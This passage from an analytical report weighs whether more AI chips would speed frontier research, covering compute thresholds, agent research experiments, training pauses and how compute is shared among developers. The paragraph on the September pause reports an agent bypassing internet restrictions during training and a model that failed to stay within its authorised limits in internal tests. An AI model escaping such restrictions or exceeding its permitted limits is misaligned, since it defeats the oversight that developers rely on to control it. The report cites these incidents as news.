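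The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year instead of 3×, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But research effort may also be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. So the calculation is weak evidence that research isn't yet accelerating by itself.

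Below the threshold, progress with a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow, so developers need more chips just to maintain the current pace. A shortage also interrupts a slower cycle in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. Anthropic can raise the money, but it buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for anything it needs sooner.

One experiment suggests that spending more on AI agents to do research soon stops helping. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed and kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

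Chips play a large role even in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where AI automates AI research in 2027. The leading company in the scenario uses only 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers, but 35% for their experiments and another 20% to generate training data.

### What more chips would not fix

Some improvements credited to algorithms came from better training data. Beren Millidge, a researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues, thinks most of them did. Developers can filter their existing text only once, but they can keep creating new tasks for reinforcement learning. Chips help with this when a model writes and checks the tasks, but they help much less with skills that take months of real-world results to judge.

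The benefit of more chips also depends on how developers can check whether a change works. An AI agent can test thousands of versions of a program to find a faster one, because speed is easy to measure. A new model design may show its value only in a large training run, and more chips would directly help developers test it. Developers lack a good test for abilities such as research judgement, so extra compute may raise benchmark scores without making the models much more useful.

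Developers also paused some work in 2026 for safety and security reasons. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened safeguards, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

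In September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions during a training run, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

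More chips would not have prevented these pauses. Extra compute could allow more monitoring, but engineers would still have to find the fault, fix it and decide whether the fix is good enough. If a developer's compute grows 4× a year, a two-week delay sets it back about as much as having 5% less compute, and a pause of several months would cancel the whole gain from 50% more chips. The loss may be smaller, because the chips can serve customers or run other experiments during a pause.

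Competition may discourage longer pauses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

### Would more supply help the leaders or their rivals?

The five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or roughly 30% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's median estimates.

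| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The leading AI companies are likely to get new supply first. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If both companies grew 4× a year and the total 3×, their combined share would rise from 15% to 26% in two years. They have also signed contracts for much of the capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver.

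Some capacity has moved from a smaller competitor to larger ones. SpaceX built data centres for its own models and now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract is worth up to $120.5 billion. Chinese developers face export controls and also have less money to compete with. Epoch AI reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

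A large enough increase in chip supply would still reach companies other than the five leading developers. The world probably added about 35 million H100e in 2026. A 50% increase would add about 17 million more, almost three times what those five developers combined were using at the end of 2025. The five would struggle to pay for all of it at once, so rental prices would probably fall. Developers without long contracts would benefit most, because they now pay the highest prices.

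Followers may also need less compute than leaders to reach the same point, because they can copy what has worked, but the evidence that they can skip experiments is thin. If final runs cost $500 million and make up 10% of a leader's research compute, the leader spends $5 billion in total. A follower whose final runs make up 22.6%, MiniMax's share, would spend $2.2 billion. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax also had help from its rivals' models; Anthropic says it collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for use in training.

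According to Epoch AI, the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. At the trend rate of 12× a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 in four months. If everyone's supply rose by the same percentage, that gap would stay the same, although more companies would have enough compute to train a model of any given ability. Followers would catch up only if their compute grew faster than the leaders'.
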